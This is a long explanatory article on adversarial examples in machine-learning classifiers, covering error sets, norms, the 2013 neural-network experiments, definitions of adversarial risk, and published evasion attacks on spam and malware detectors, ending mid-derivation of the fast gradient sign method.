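# Adversarial examples as model error: how attackers find the inputs a classifier gets wrong

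## Classifiers, their errors and the first adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input found by searching for one that a machine-learning classifier labels wrongly. The search usually starts from an input that the classifier gets right and changes it slightly, often so slightly that a person sees no difference. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but gives a nearly identical copy a wrong label, such as "ostrich". Researchers have known of the effect in neural networks since 2013 and still disagree about what it is. On one account, adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes of the kind every imperfect classifier makes, and the attacker's skill is in finding those that random testing misses. On the main rival account, the classifier uses patterns that do correlate with the label in the data, but that people cannot see and a small change can erase.

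### Regions, boundaries and the size of a change

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels with grey levels between 0 and 1, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 784 coordinates. This space of all possible images is called the input space. Most of the images in it are static, which is what 784 random grey levels produce, but the classifier has to label these as digits too because its list has no other labels. So f divides the input space into ten regions, one per digit, and each region may consist of several separate pieces.

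A neural network makes this division by computing a score for every label and giving the label with the highest score. The decision boundary is the surface where the two highest scores tie, so an image that crosses it gets a different label.

An example with two pixels is enough to show the arithmetic and, unlike one with 784, can be drawn. Suppose a classifier with the labels A and B computes z = 4x₁ − 3x₂ from the two grey levels, and outputs A when z is above zero. Its decision boundary is the line 4x₁ = 3x₂. The image (0.5, 0.5) has z = 0.5, so the classifier labels it A, which we assume is correct.

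Developers train a classifier by reducing its loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on an example. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. In the two-pixel case, the usual conversion, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns z = 0.5 into a probability of 0.62 for A, and the loss is 0.47. At z = 3, the loss would be 0.05.

The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each number it depends on. In training, those numbers are the weights, here 4 and −3, which the developer adjusts to reduce the loss. Anyone who knows the weights can also hold them fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how each pixel affects the loss. For the image (0.5, 0.5), this gradient is about (−1.5, 1.1), so lowering the first pixel and raising the second increases the loss.

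We now apply the change r = (−0.08, 0.06), which follows that direction. Its l2 norm, or straight-line length, is √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.1. Its l-infinity norm, the largest change to any single pixel, is 0.08. The image moves to (0.42, 0.56), where z = 1.68 − 1.68 = 0. This point is on the boundary, and any further push in that direction makes the image a B. The change (0.06, 0.08) has the same l2 and l-infinity norms, but it leaves z at 0.5 because it moves the image parallel to the boundary. We can therefore tell little about a change's effect from its size unless we also know its direction.

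With more pixels, the two norms can differ widely. If each of MNIST's 784 pixels shifts by 0.06, the l-infinity norm is still 0.06, but the l2 norm is 0.06 × √784, or about 1.7. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared the norms on real digits. Under l2, the closest pair with different labels was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83, yet a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel was 4.8 from its own clean original. Under l-infinity, the distances were in a more sensible order, with the noisy 4 only 0.3 from its original and digits with different labels at least 0.76 apart. Whether two images are close therefore depends on the norm, and no norm matches human judgement of what has changed.

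### What test error leaves out

Developers test a classifier by counting its mistakes on images that they set aside and did not use in training. If it gets 154 of 10,000 test images wrong, its test error is 1.54%. The test error estimates an average, the probability of a mistake on an input from the same source as the test images. Statisticians call such inputs independent and identically distributed, meaning that no draw affects another and all come from one distribution.

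Goodfellow explains that an attacker can break either part of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. The attacker can change the distribution by choosing unusual inputs. For example, Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the photo only as "material". The attacker can also break independence by finding one input that the classifier gets wrong and sending it every time. A system with an accurately measured test error of 1.54% is then wrong on 100% of the attacker's inputs.

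Honest users cause a milder version of this problem. Mądry and Kolter point out in *Adversarial Robustness* that developers measure performance as the fraction of mistakes in testing, while in practice people use the systems on data from distributions other than the training distribution. This shift may raise the error rate, but it doesn't target the errors as an attacker does. The average error rate doesn't show how hard the errors are to find, because it measures only their total probability, not where they lie.

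### Spam filters

Spammers had worked this out well before anyone tried it on photographs. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who is penalised for each change to a message. Their filter was naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the weights and flags the message if the total passes a threshold. The adversary looks for the changes that bring the total below the threshold with the smallest total penalty. In the simplest version, the adversary can only add words, up to 20 of them, and the best plan is to start with those most strongly associated with ordinary mail. On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 before tampering and all 481 after it. A second filter, designed to expect this strategy, missed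 93. That result assumed that each side knew the other's parameters. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that real attackers do not know the classifier perfectly. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, words that the spammer had overused stopped counting as signs of ordinary mail, fell out of use and then became signs of ordinary mail again, and the filter's performance swung between two values.

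Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the start of the research field to this work. The filters were linear, meaning they added up weighted evidence as the two-pixel classifier does, and for some years researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. Biggio and Roli recall a 2013 study of malicious PDF files in which the most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of the samples past a nonlinear detector. They argue that the strategy suited linear classifiers and was too simple for this one. In the same year, Biggio and others evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, by following the input gradient.

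### The 2013 experiments

Goodfellow says computer vision came to the subject late because, until about 2013, image classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary test images that a strange one was of no special interest. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) then reported strange mistakes in some of the best networks of the day. Goodfellow, one of its seven authors, coined the name "adversarial examples" while they were writing it. He now prefers a broader definition that covers any input designed to cause a mistake, however large the change, including the apple in its bag. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) made the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award and credited it with helping to start research on both attacks and defences.

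They had not set out to attack anything. According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to see what networks had learned, and so looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change visibly. For an image x with m pixel values and a wrong label l of their choosing, the problem was to find the change r that does the following:

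minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The first condition demands the wrong label. The second keeps every pixel within the range of a valid image. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they solved an easier problem in its place:

minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here the loss is low when the network gives the wrong label l a high probability. The first term keeps the image near its starting point, the second pulls it towards l, and c sets the balance. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that uses gradients, and repeated this for different values of c to find the smallest change that still produced the label l. (The paper specifies the minimum c, which seems to be a slip, since a larger c makes for smaller changes.) With a convex loss, one shaped like a single bowl, this procedure would give the exact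 answer. The loss of a neural network has many dips, so the result is an approximation, which can overestimate the distance to the nearest image with label l but cannot underestimate it.

They ran the search on three image datasets. For MNIST, they trained linear classifiers, small networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they used AlexNet, a leading network at the time. For the third dataset, some ten million unlabelled YouTube images, they used a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from those images, and added a simple car detector to it.

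The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. They measure the changes by distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel, which is the l2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of pixels. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, that is less than two of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file, and they had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print. On MNIST, changes with an average distortion of 0.058, or about 1.6 in l2 norm, made a network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassify every training image. The network had classified all the unaltered training images correctly, and its test error was 1.64%.

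By contrast, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the size of the searched changes, caused that network no errors on the same images. Raising the standard deviation to 0.3 produced a 5% error rate. At a standard deviation of 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, the classification in the paper's illustration was still right about half the time.

The classifiers with lower error rates in the paper's main table were also not consistently farther from their errors. The least accurate of the six MNIST classifiers was a linear one trained with an extreme penalty on large weights. It got 20% of the test images wrong, yet its average distance to an error, 0.14, was the longest of the six. The most accurate classifier had a test error of 1.54% and an average distance of 0.065. Six classifiers are a small sample, and the penalty that made the linear one inaccurate also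 made its output less sensitive to any change in the input.

### The same images, other networks

Changes this delicate might work only on the network they were computed for, so Szegedy and colleagues fed the altered images to their other classifiers. Some of the resulting error rates overstate the effect, because the restrained linear classifier already got 21% of the training images wrong and did about as badly on several sets of altered ones. The two small neural networks are a better test because they made no mistakes on the clean training images. The 100-unit network misclassified 20.3% of the images made for the 200-unit network, and the 200-unit network misclassified 6.6% of those made for the 100-unit network. Random noise larger than these changes caused no errors in either network.

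A second experiment tested whether the shared errors came from shared training data. The researchers split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different layer sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. They then altered the test images to make each network in turn misclassify them, and afterwards enlarged the same changes to a distortion of 0.1, keeping their direction.

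| Change to the test images | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Made for A (distortion 0.062) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B (0.059) | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C (0.058) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise (0.06) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
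| Made for C, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise (0.1) | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size the changes transfer weakly, because the search stops as soon as an image crosses the first network's boundary, and so small a change is often not enough to cross another network's. When the changes made for A are enlarged by about 60%, B misclassifies almost all the images, and C, which was trained on none of A's training images, misclassifies 43% of the test set. Random noise of the same size barely affects any of the three. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal" and do not come merely from overfitting to one model or one selection of training data.

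They also mixed a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network. This brought its test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with a penalty on large weights alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The error fell only when they generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images, and they called the result preliminary.

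### The pocket conjecture

None of this explains how a network can classify 98% of test images correctly when almost every test image has a misclassified image close to it. To look for a cause, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a change in its input. The bounds run from 2.75 for the first layer to 11 for the fifth, and the product of all eight is nearly 800,000. They noted that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, from a reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, call this explanation "not very persuasive" because such a bound applies to the whole input space and gives little information about the neighbourhood of a given image.

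The paper's better-known suggestion was that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image is unlikely to hit. Its closing discussion compared the errors to the rational numbers. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, yet a real number picked at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. If errors were spread through the input space in the same way, a test set would almost never contain one, even though every test image would have one right beside it.

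This argument works logically. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) gives the example of a classifier of real numbers that is wrong on the rational ones, and so has errors arbitrarily close to every number it gets right. At the Carnegie Mellon reading group, Martin Azizyan pointed out that a classifier could always be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its expected error.

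The idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets, like fractions on a line, is much less convincing as a description of neural networks. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective* raises the question of how training would produce such an odd rule. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the high nonlinearity of deep networks makes the pockets possible, but they did not explain in detail how training would create them. The comparison with fractions also cannot be literally true, because a network's scores vary continuously with the pixels. If a wrong label wins by some margin at one point, it also wins at every point close enough to it, so errors of that kind fill small volumes, while fractions on a line do not. The transfer results also fit the conjecture poorly, since networks with different training data would not be expected to have their scattered pockets in the same places. Szegedy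 and colleagues offered the idea only as a possible explanation and said they did not know how often such errors occur. Later work turned against it, and the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites evidence that the errors span large, high-dimensional regions.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists other explanations that followed, including that networks are too nonlinear, that they are too linear, that they have too few training examples, that they err in rare cases, and that images contain both robust and fragile features. These explanations all address two questions that the 2013 experiments left open. The first is why a standard minimisation algorithm could find errors for every image when larger random noise hardly ever caused one. The second is why the errors are so close to the original images. At the same reading group in 2014, David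 Choi wondered whether this closeness might be a generic effect of very high dimensions, where most of a region's volume lies near its surface and most points are therefore a short step from some boundary.

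## What counts as an error, and what a high-error region is

The 2013 networks misclassified few test images, yet almost every test image was close to an input they got wrong. Both can be true because a low error rate on test images doesn't mean that the nearest error is far away.

### How much error, and how near

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines the error set, E, as all the inputs that a classifier labels wrongly. The error rate, μ(E), is the probability that an input drawn from a given distribution falls in E, and test error is an estimate of this probability. The distance to the nearest error, d(x, E), is how far an input x must move, in a given norm, to reach E. This distance is zero if the classifier already gets x wrong.

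The error rate does not fix the distance. Take inputs uniform between −1 and 1, and a classifier that is wrong on 10% of them. If its errors form one block from 0.8 to 1, the average distance to the nearest error is 0.81. If they form 100 slivers of width 0.002, one every 0.02, the average is about 0.004. A test set would give both classifiers the same score. But an attacker who can move an input by 0.01 succeeds on 10.5% of inputs against the block and on all of them against the slivers. Making each sliver a thousand times thinner cuts the error rate to 0.01%, and the attacker still succeeds every time. (In high dimensions, errors don't need to be scattered like this to be close to most inputs.)

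The error rate also depends on the distribution, even when E stays the same. The small 2013 network that made no mistakes on its training images got 5% of them wrong under heavy noise. Ford and colleagues therefore treat natural and corrupted images as separate distributions. They measure corruption robustness as the probability that a corrupted image falls outside E, and adversarial robustness as the probability that a natural image is farther from E than the attacker's budget ε. In both cases they assume that a corrupted image keeps the true label of the clean one, which is safe for faint noise but less so for large changes.

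### Three ways to count a successful attack

Suppose an attacker moves an input from x to x′. Write f for the classifier's label and c for the true label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had compared the new answer f(x′) with three different things:

- **Error region:** the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the classifier is wrong about the new input.
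- **Prediction change:** it succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the classifier's answer has changed.
- **Corrupted instance:** it succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x), so the new answer differs from the original input's true label.

Under each definition, the adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has a successful x′ within the budget, where x′ may be x itself.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the definitions can differ. Inputs are again uniform between −1 and 1. The true label is "high" above 0 and "low" otherwise, but the classifier's threshold is 0.2, so it is wrong between 0 and 0.2, and μ(E) = 0.10. With a budget of 0.1, only inputs between −0.1 and 0.3 matter. They fall into four groups, each with a probability of 0.05.

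| Input x | What the attacker can do | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0 | Make the true label "high" while the classifier still answers "low" | Yes | No | No |
| 0 to 0.1 | Leave it alone, since the answer is already wrong | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | Leave it alone, or push it past 0.2, which corrects the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Make the classifier answer "low" while the true label stays "high" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
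| **Risk** | | **0.20** | **0.10** | **0.15** |

The error-region risk is the largest because it counts every input within 0.1 of E. The prediction-change risk happens to equal the clean error rate, but it counts a different set of inputs. Half of this risk comes from inputs where the attacker's move turns a wrong answer into a right one. No move within the budget changes the answer for inputs between 0 and 0.1, so the prediction-change risk omits them even though the classifier already gets them wrong. The corrupted-instance risk includes those inputs but omits the ones just below 0, where a move can change the true label but not the classifier's answer.

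If the classifier's threshold is instead at 0, the classifier is perfect, and the error-region risk falls to zero because there are no wrong inputs to reach. The other two definitions still give a risk of 0.10, since an input at 0.05 can cross the threshold and get a different answer, even though the new answer is correct. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition because it is the only one of the three that guarantees a mistake. They also mention other researchers' stricter rule, which requires f(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′) and subtracts the clean error rate. In the original example, this leaves only the inputs between 0.2 and 0.3, for a risk of 0.05.

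The three definitions agree if the classifier is right about every starting input and no change within the budget alters a true label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, argue that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small changes, so the choice of definition makes little practical difference. Their argument seems fair for invisible changes to photographs, but it isn't true in general.

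Diochnos and colleagues give a case where the choice matters a great deal. The inputs are random strings of bits, and the true label is "yes" if every bit on a certain list is 1. The classifier uses the same kind of rule with its own list, which can be much too long if FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produced it. Suppose the true list has five bits and the classifier's list has those five plus 95 others. The classifier then answers "no" to almost everything and is wrong about 3% of the time. To change its answer, an attacker must turn every 0 on the long list into a 1, which takes 50 flips on average. Making it wrong takes only two or three, because setting the five relevant bits to 1 changes the true label to "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

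### Changes that alter the true label

This attack changes the true label but not the classifier's answer, as the move from just below 0 did in the threshold example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call the results invariance-based adversarial examples. They arise because the classifier is not sensitive enough to changes that affect the true label, whereas the more familiar adversarial examples arise because it is too sensitive to changes that don't.

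To demonstrate the problem, Jacobsen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that can also run in reverse. Its final layer holds as many numbers as the input image, but only 1,000 of them, the class scores, affect the decision. They combined the class scores from one photograph with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network in reverse to produce a new image. It looked like the second photograph, yet the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They also used gradients to find such images for a standard network, ResNet-152, though the match was approximate.

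The same wrong input can count as either kind of adversarial example, depending on where the attacker starts. In the threshold example, 0.1 is a wrong input, so it is in E regardless of the starting point. An attacker who moves there from 0.25 changes the classifier's answer but keeps the true label, while one who moves there from −0.05 changes the true label but keeps the classifier's answer.

These changes to photographs were very large. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small ones on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, they searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing slight shifts and rotations, and used that image to decide how to change the original. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, and 40 people labelled the results. When each pixel could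 change by at most 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatically edited images and 88% of the hand-edited ones.

This can happen even though Goodfellow found that MNIST digits with different labels were at least 0.76 apart in the same norm. He compared digits that were already in the dataset, whereas Tramèr and colleagues made new ones.

The new images exposed a problem with a classifier that came with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the MNIST test images, its answer was correct and provably would stay the same under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The classifier gave the original digit's label to 96% of the 100 automatic images, but it agreed with the people on only 63% of them, and on only 12% of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is correct, but it guarantees the original answer even where people no longer think that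 answer is right.

All the other defended classifiers also agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on images that people had relabelled, and training against larger changes reduced agreement further. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had also reported that classifiers trained to withstand small changes are more vulnerable to this kind of attack. Tramèr and colleagues found that adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but not enough to match the undefended network.

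They argue that the choice of norm makes this trade-off unavoidable. Every image has a smallest change that alters its true label. A classifier that withstands only changes below that size may still be fooled by a larger but harmless one, while a classifier that withstands changes above that size will be wrong when the label really does change. To avoid this trade-off, a measure of distance would have to place each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different one. Building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

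Tramèr and colleagues suggest that such rigid classifiers do well on ordinary test images because MNIST is too tidy to expose the problem. For example, the number of pixels brighter than one half is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and remains so after changes of 0.4 per pixel. They presume that it would be a very weak sign among all the images people would recognise as digits.

### Inputs with no true label

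An image of static contains no digit, but an MNIST classifier will still label it as a 3 or a 7. Tramèr and colleagues assign such images to a "garbage class" and require the classifier to agree with people only on the rest. Static is then outside E, whatever label the classifier gives it. If every label for static counted as an error, E would fill nearly the whole input space, even for a classifier that labels every real digit correctly.

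Whether an input has a true label also depends on the list of labels. A phone that unlocks by face recognition needs only the labels "owner" and "not the owner". An image of static clearly belongs under the second, so it is an ordinary error if static unlocks the phone.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) studies a less extreme case than static. It presents 2,000 clear photographs that a standard network labelled with high confidence, though they show things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. Since none of the available labels would be right, the paper treats the confidence as the failure.

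### Changes that no real object can match

So far, every point in the input space has been an image that an attacker could save and send. Malware detectors are different because they usually work on measurements taken from a program. DREBIN, an Android malware detector, uses a list of ones and zeros to record whether an app contains each of many items, such as permissions, web addresses and pieces of text. These lists make up its feature space, but an attacker has to send it an app rather than a list.

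DREBIN adds up weighted evidence, so an attacker can easily compute which ones and zeros to change, but there may be no working app with the resulting list. Removing a permission might disable the malicious function, and adding an item usually brings others with it, because new code needs parameters and supporting libraries. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem and calls these extra changes side-effect features.

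Suppose an app has a score of 1.0 and the detector flags anything above 0. The attacker finds a harmless-looking component with a weight of −1.2, which should bring the score down to −0.2. But the component only runs with a library whose weight is +0.5, so the real score is 0.3 and the detector still flags the app. A different library could have lowered the score further. In general, the attacker cannot calculate the total effect of adding a component in advance and has to build the app and test it.

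Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on the real object can succeed only if an attack in feature space succeeds within the limits that apply there. A successful feature-space attack is enough if the attacker can also give a real object any allowed feature values, as with the pixels of an image file. An attacker who can do this for only some features can search among those alone. A modified malicious app must also keep its malicious function, look plausible to an analyst and survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code.

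They then built an attack that meets these requirements. It takes working code from harmless apps, along with everything that code needs to run, and transplants it into malicious ones. In experiments on a collection of 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. The attacker in these experiments had complete knowledge of the detector.

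Points in E that are close to an input in feature space therefore pose no threat if no real app has those features. Malware authors also have no reason to limit how many features they change, so a long distance to E offers little protection.

### Attackers who need no small change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, extend this last point to most of the field. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the data and may change it by at most ε in some norm. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face such limits. They distinguish five sets of rules:

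| What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | They found no convincing case |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alerting the guards |
| Anything that delivers a certain content or function | Spam and malware |
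| Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated boxing match don't mind an odd border around the picture, so the pirate doesn't need to hide it. Gilmer and colleagues are also unconvinced by the popular example of a subtly altered stop sign that causes a self-driving car to crash. Anyone who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign or knock it over. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down.

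"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes a simple check for defence papers, called the test set attack. The attacker sends ordinary, unmodified inputs until the classifier makes a mistake. Against a classifier with a test error of 1.54%, this takes about 65 tries on average. Many of the defences the paper reviews increased the test error, which makes this attack easier. The paper also collects photographs that people had used to fool Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, including one of a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The photographers presumably had no expertise in machine learning and did not try to be subtle.

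This is a strong argument about security, but small changes are still useful for research. As Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge, researchers can safely give an image the same label as a labelled one that is very close to it. They can then check millions of new inputs without asking anyone what they show. For larger changes, a person has to look at the image, as the 40 people did in the MNIST study.

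### From single errors to high-error regions

A high-error region is a part of the input space where the error rate, under a stated distribution, is much higher than the overall rate. In the threshold example, the interval from −0.1 to 0.3 is one, because the classifier is wrong on half of it and on only 10% of all inputs. An attacker can reuse a single misclassified input, such as 0.1, only until the defender blocks it, but can keep finding new errors in a region. An attacker who can use any error will therefore prefer a region. A developer can also sample from a region to measure its error rate.

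Rotated and shifted images are natural places to look for high-error regions. Gilmer and colleagues note that people hardly notice a one-pixel shift, although it is large in any of the usual norms. Shifting a white vertical stroke, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, sideways by one pixel on a black background changes 40 pixels by the maximum amount, which gives an l2 norm of 6.3. The changes found by search in the 2013 MNIST experiment averaged only about 1.6. Tilting the stroke by ten degrees also makes a large difference, since its ends move nearly two pixels. Both images still show a 1, but a search limited to small changes would never reach them. A developer can test whether tilted digits form a high-error region by rotating the test images by random angles and counting the mistakes.

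Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best MNIST defence, designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit and repeated this until the classifier made a mistake. The median number of tries was six, which would mean an error rate of about 11% if every try had the same chance of causing a mistake. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, a classifier with this defence got 99% of clean digits right. When Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background freely but not the digit, the defence failed every time.

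They also suggest that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees in a separate passage. He argues that volume is usually irrelevant, and that for security it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction raises the loss. The resulting images take up no volume, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify them. This is a good reason to define a high-error region by its error rate under a stated distribution rather than by its size.

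Classifiers also get ordinary photographs wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues collected examples in a dataset called ImageNet-A. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so a typical mistake would be calling a Persian cat a candle. They downloaded photographs of these classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They kept a photograph only if both versions got it wrong in all ten crops and gave the correct class no more than 15% confidence.

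Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter. The researchers then limited how often each type of confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 clear ones by hand. The full collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. DenseNet-121, a network not used to select the photographs, got about 2% of them right, although such networks usually score at least 90% on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

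The 2% accuracy is a poor guide to how often DenseNet-121 is wrong on photographs in general, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose these for being hard. It does show that different networks share many errors. The errors also seem not to have been especially rare, since 11% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs passed the filter, though some of those were probably unclear or mislabelled.

Some of the mistakes also suggest high-error regions that a person could describe. The networks tended to associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, so photographs of snow without a shovel would be worth testing. The answers for a series of frames of a swimming alligator included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

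Newer models do better on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that improved architectures helped more than the usual ways of altering the training images. Developers now also use ImageNet-A to test models that learn from images paired with text and can classify photographs without specific training on ImageNet. *TuringViT* (2026) reports particularly clear gains on it. In *IronViT* (2026), two models trained directly on images and text had the best average across ImageNet and four harder variants, including ImageNet-A. But the collection contains the errors of two ResNet-50 networks from 2019, so a high score mainly shows that a new model doesn't share them. To find the new model's own errors, someone would have to repeat the filtering with that model.

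## How an attacker who has the model finds errors

Hendrycks and colleagues collected errors by running many photographs through a network and keeping those it got wrong. An attacker with white-box access, meaning one who knows the model's weights, doesn't have to wait for mistakes, because they can use the weights to compute the input gradient, as in the two-pixel example. For an MNIST digit, this takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. An attacker who could only observe the loss would have to change each of the 784 pixels slightly, one at a time, to learn the gradient.

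White-box attacks use the gradient to move from a correctly labelled input towards the error set. Some limit the size of the change and search for any error within that limit, while others search for the smallest change that produces an error.

### Evading malware detectors

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, described such an attack on detectors of malicious files. The paper first appeared in 2013, and the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits it with first treating the evasion of PDF malware detectors as an optimisation problem. The detector computes a score g(x) and flags a file if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and solves:

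minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures how much the file has changed, and d_max is the largest change allowed. The 2013 search on images looked for the smallest change that produced the wrong label. Biggio and colleagues instead push the score as low as d_max allows, because a defender could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that only just passes.

This plan has a weakness. Training shapes the score only where there are training data, so elsewhere it can take almost any value. A descent may wander into an empty part of the feature space and stop on a plateau where the detector still flags the file. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate files:

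minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ. The function k is largest when x coincides with xᵢ and falls with distance, at a rate set by h, so the sum is high where legitimate files are dense. The weight λ sets how much the sum counts. At each step, the attack computes the gradient of the whole expression and moves a fixed distance in the opposite direction. If the result exceeds the budget, the attack moves it back to the limit.

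They first tried this on MNIST, with a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s. The attack could change a 3 by 5,000 grey levels in total, or about 6 of the 256 levels per pixel on average. Without the density term, the classifier soon labelled the image a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7. People might disagree about that image's true label, so it is a less clear case of an error.

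For the PDF detectors, the features were counts of about 100 keywords in the file's structure. Removing an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half for training and half for testing, and set each detector to flag 0.5% of the harmless ones. Once the attack had added 5 to 10 keywords, a linear detector missed almost every malicious file. The linear detector's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight did most to make a file look harmless, usually "/Linearized".

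Neural networks seemed much harder to evade. Their scores were nearly flat away from the decision boundary, so for most malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps. Adding the density term gave the descent a direction to follow, and the attack succeeded much more often. The networks and the budget were the same in both tests, so the first attack had failed to find errors that were within its budget.

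### One step in the right direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued from simple arithmetic that finding an error may take only one step. Suppose a linear classifier has the score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. Changing coordinate i by ηᵢ changes the score by wᵢηᵢ, which is largest, at ε|wᵢ|, when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The best change is therefore ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), or εmn if the average size of a weight is m.

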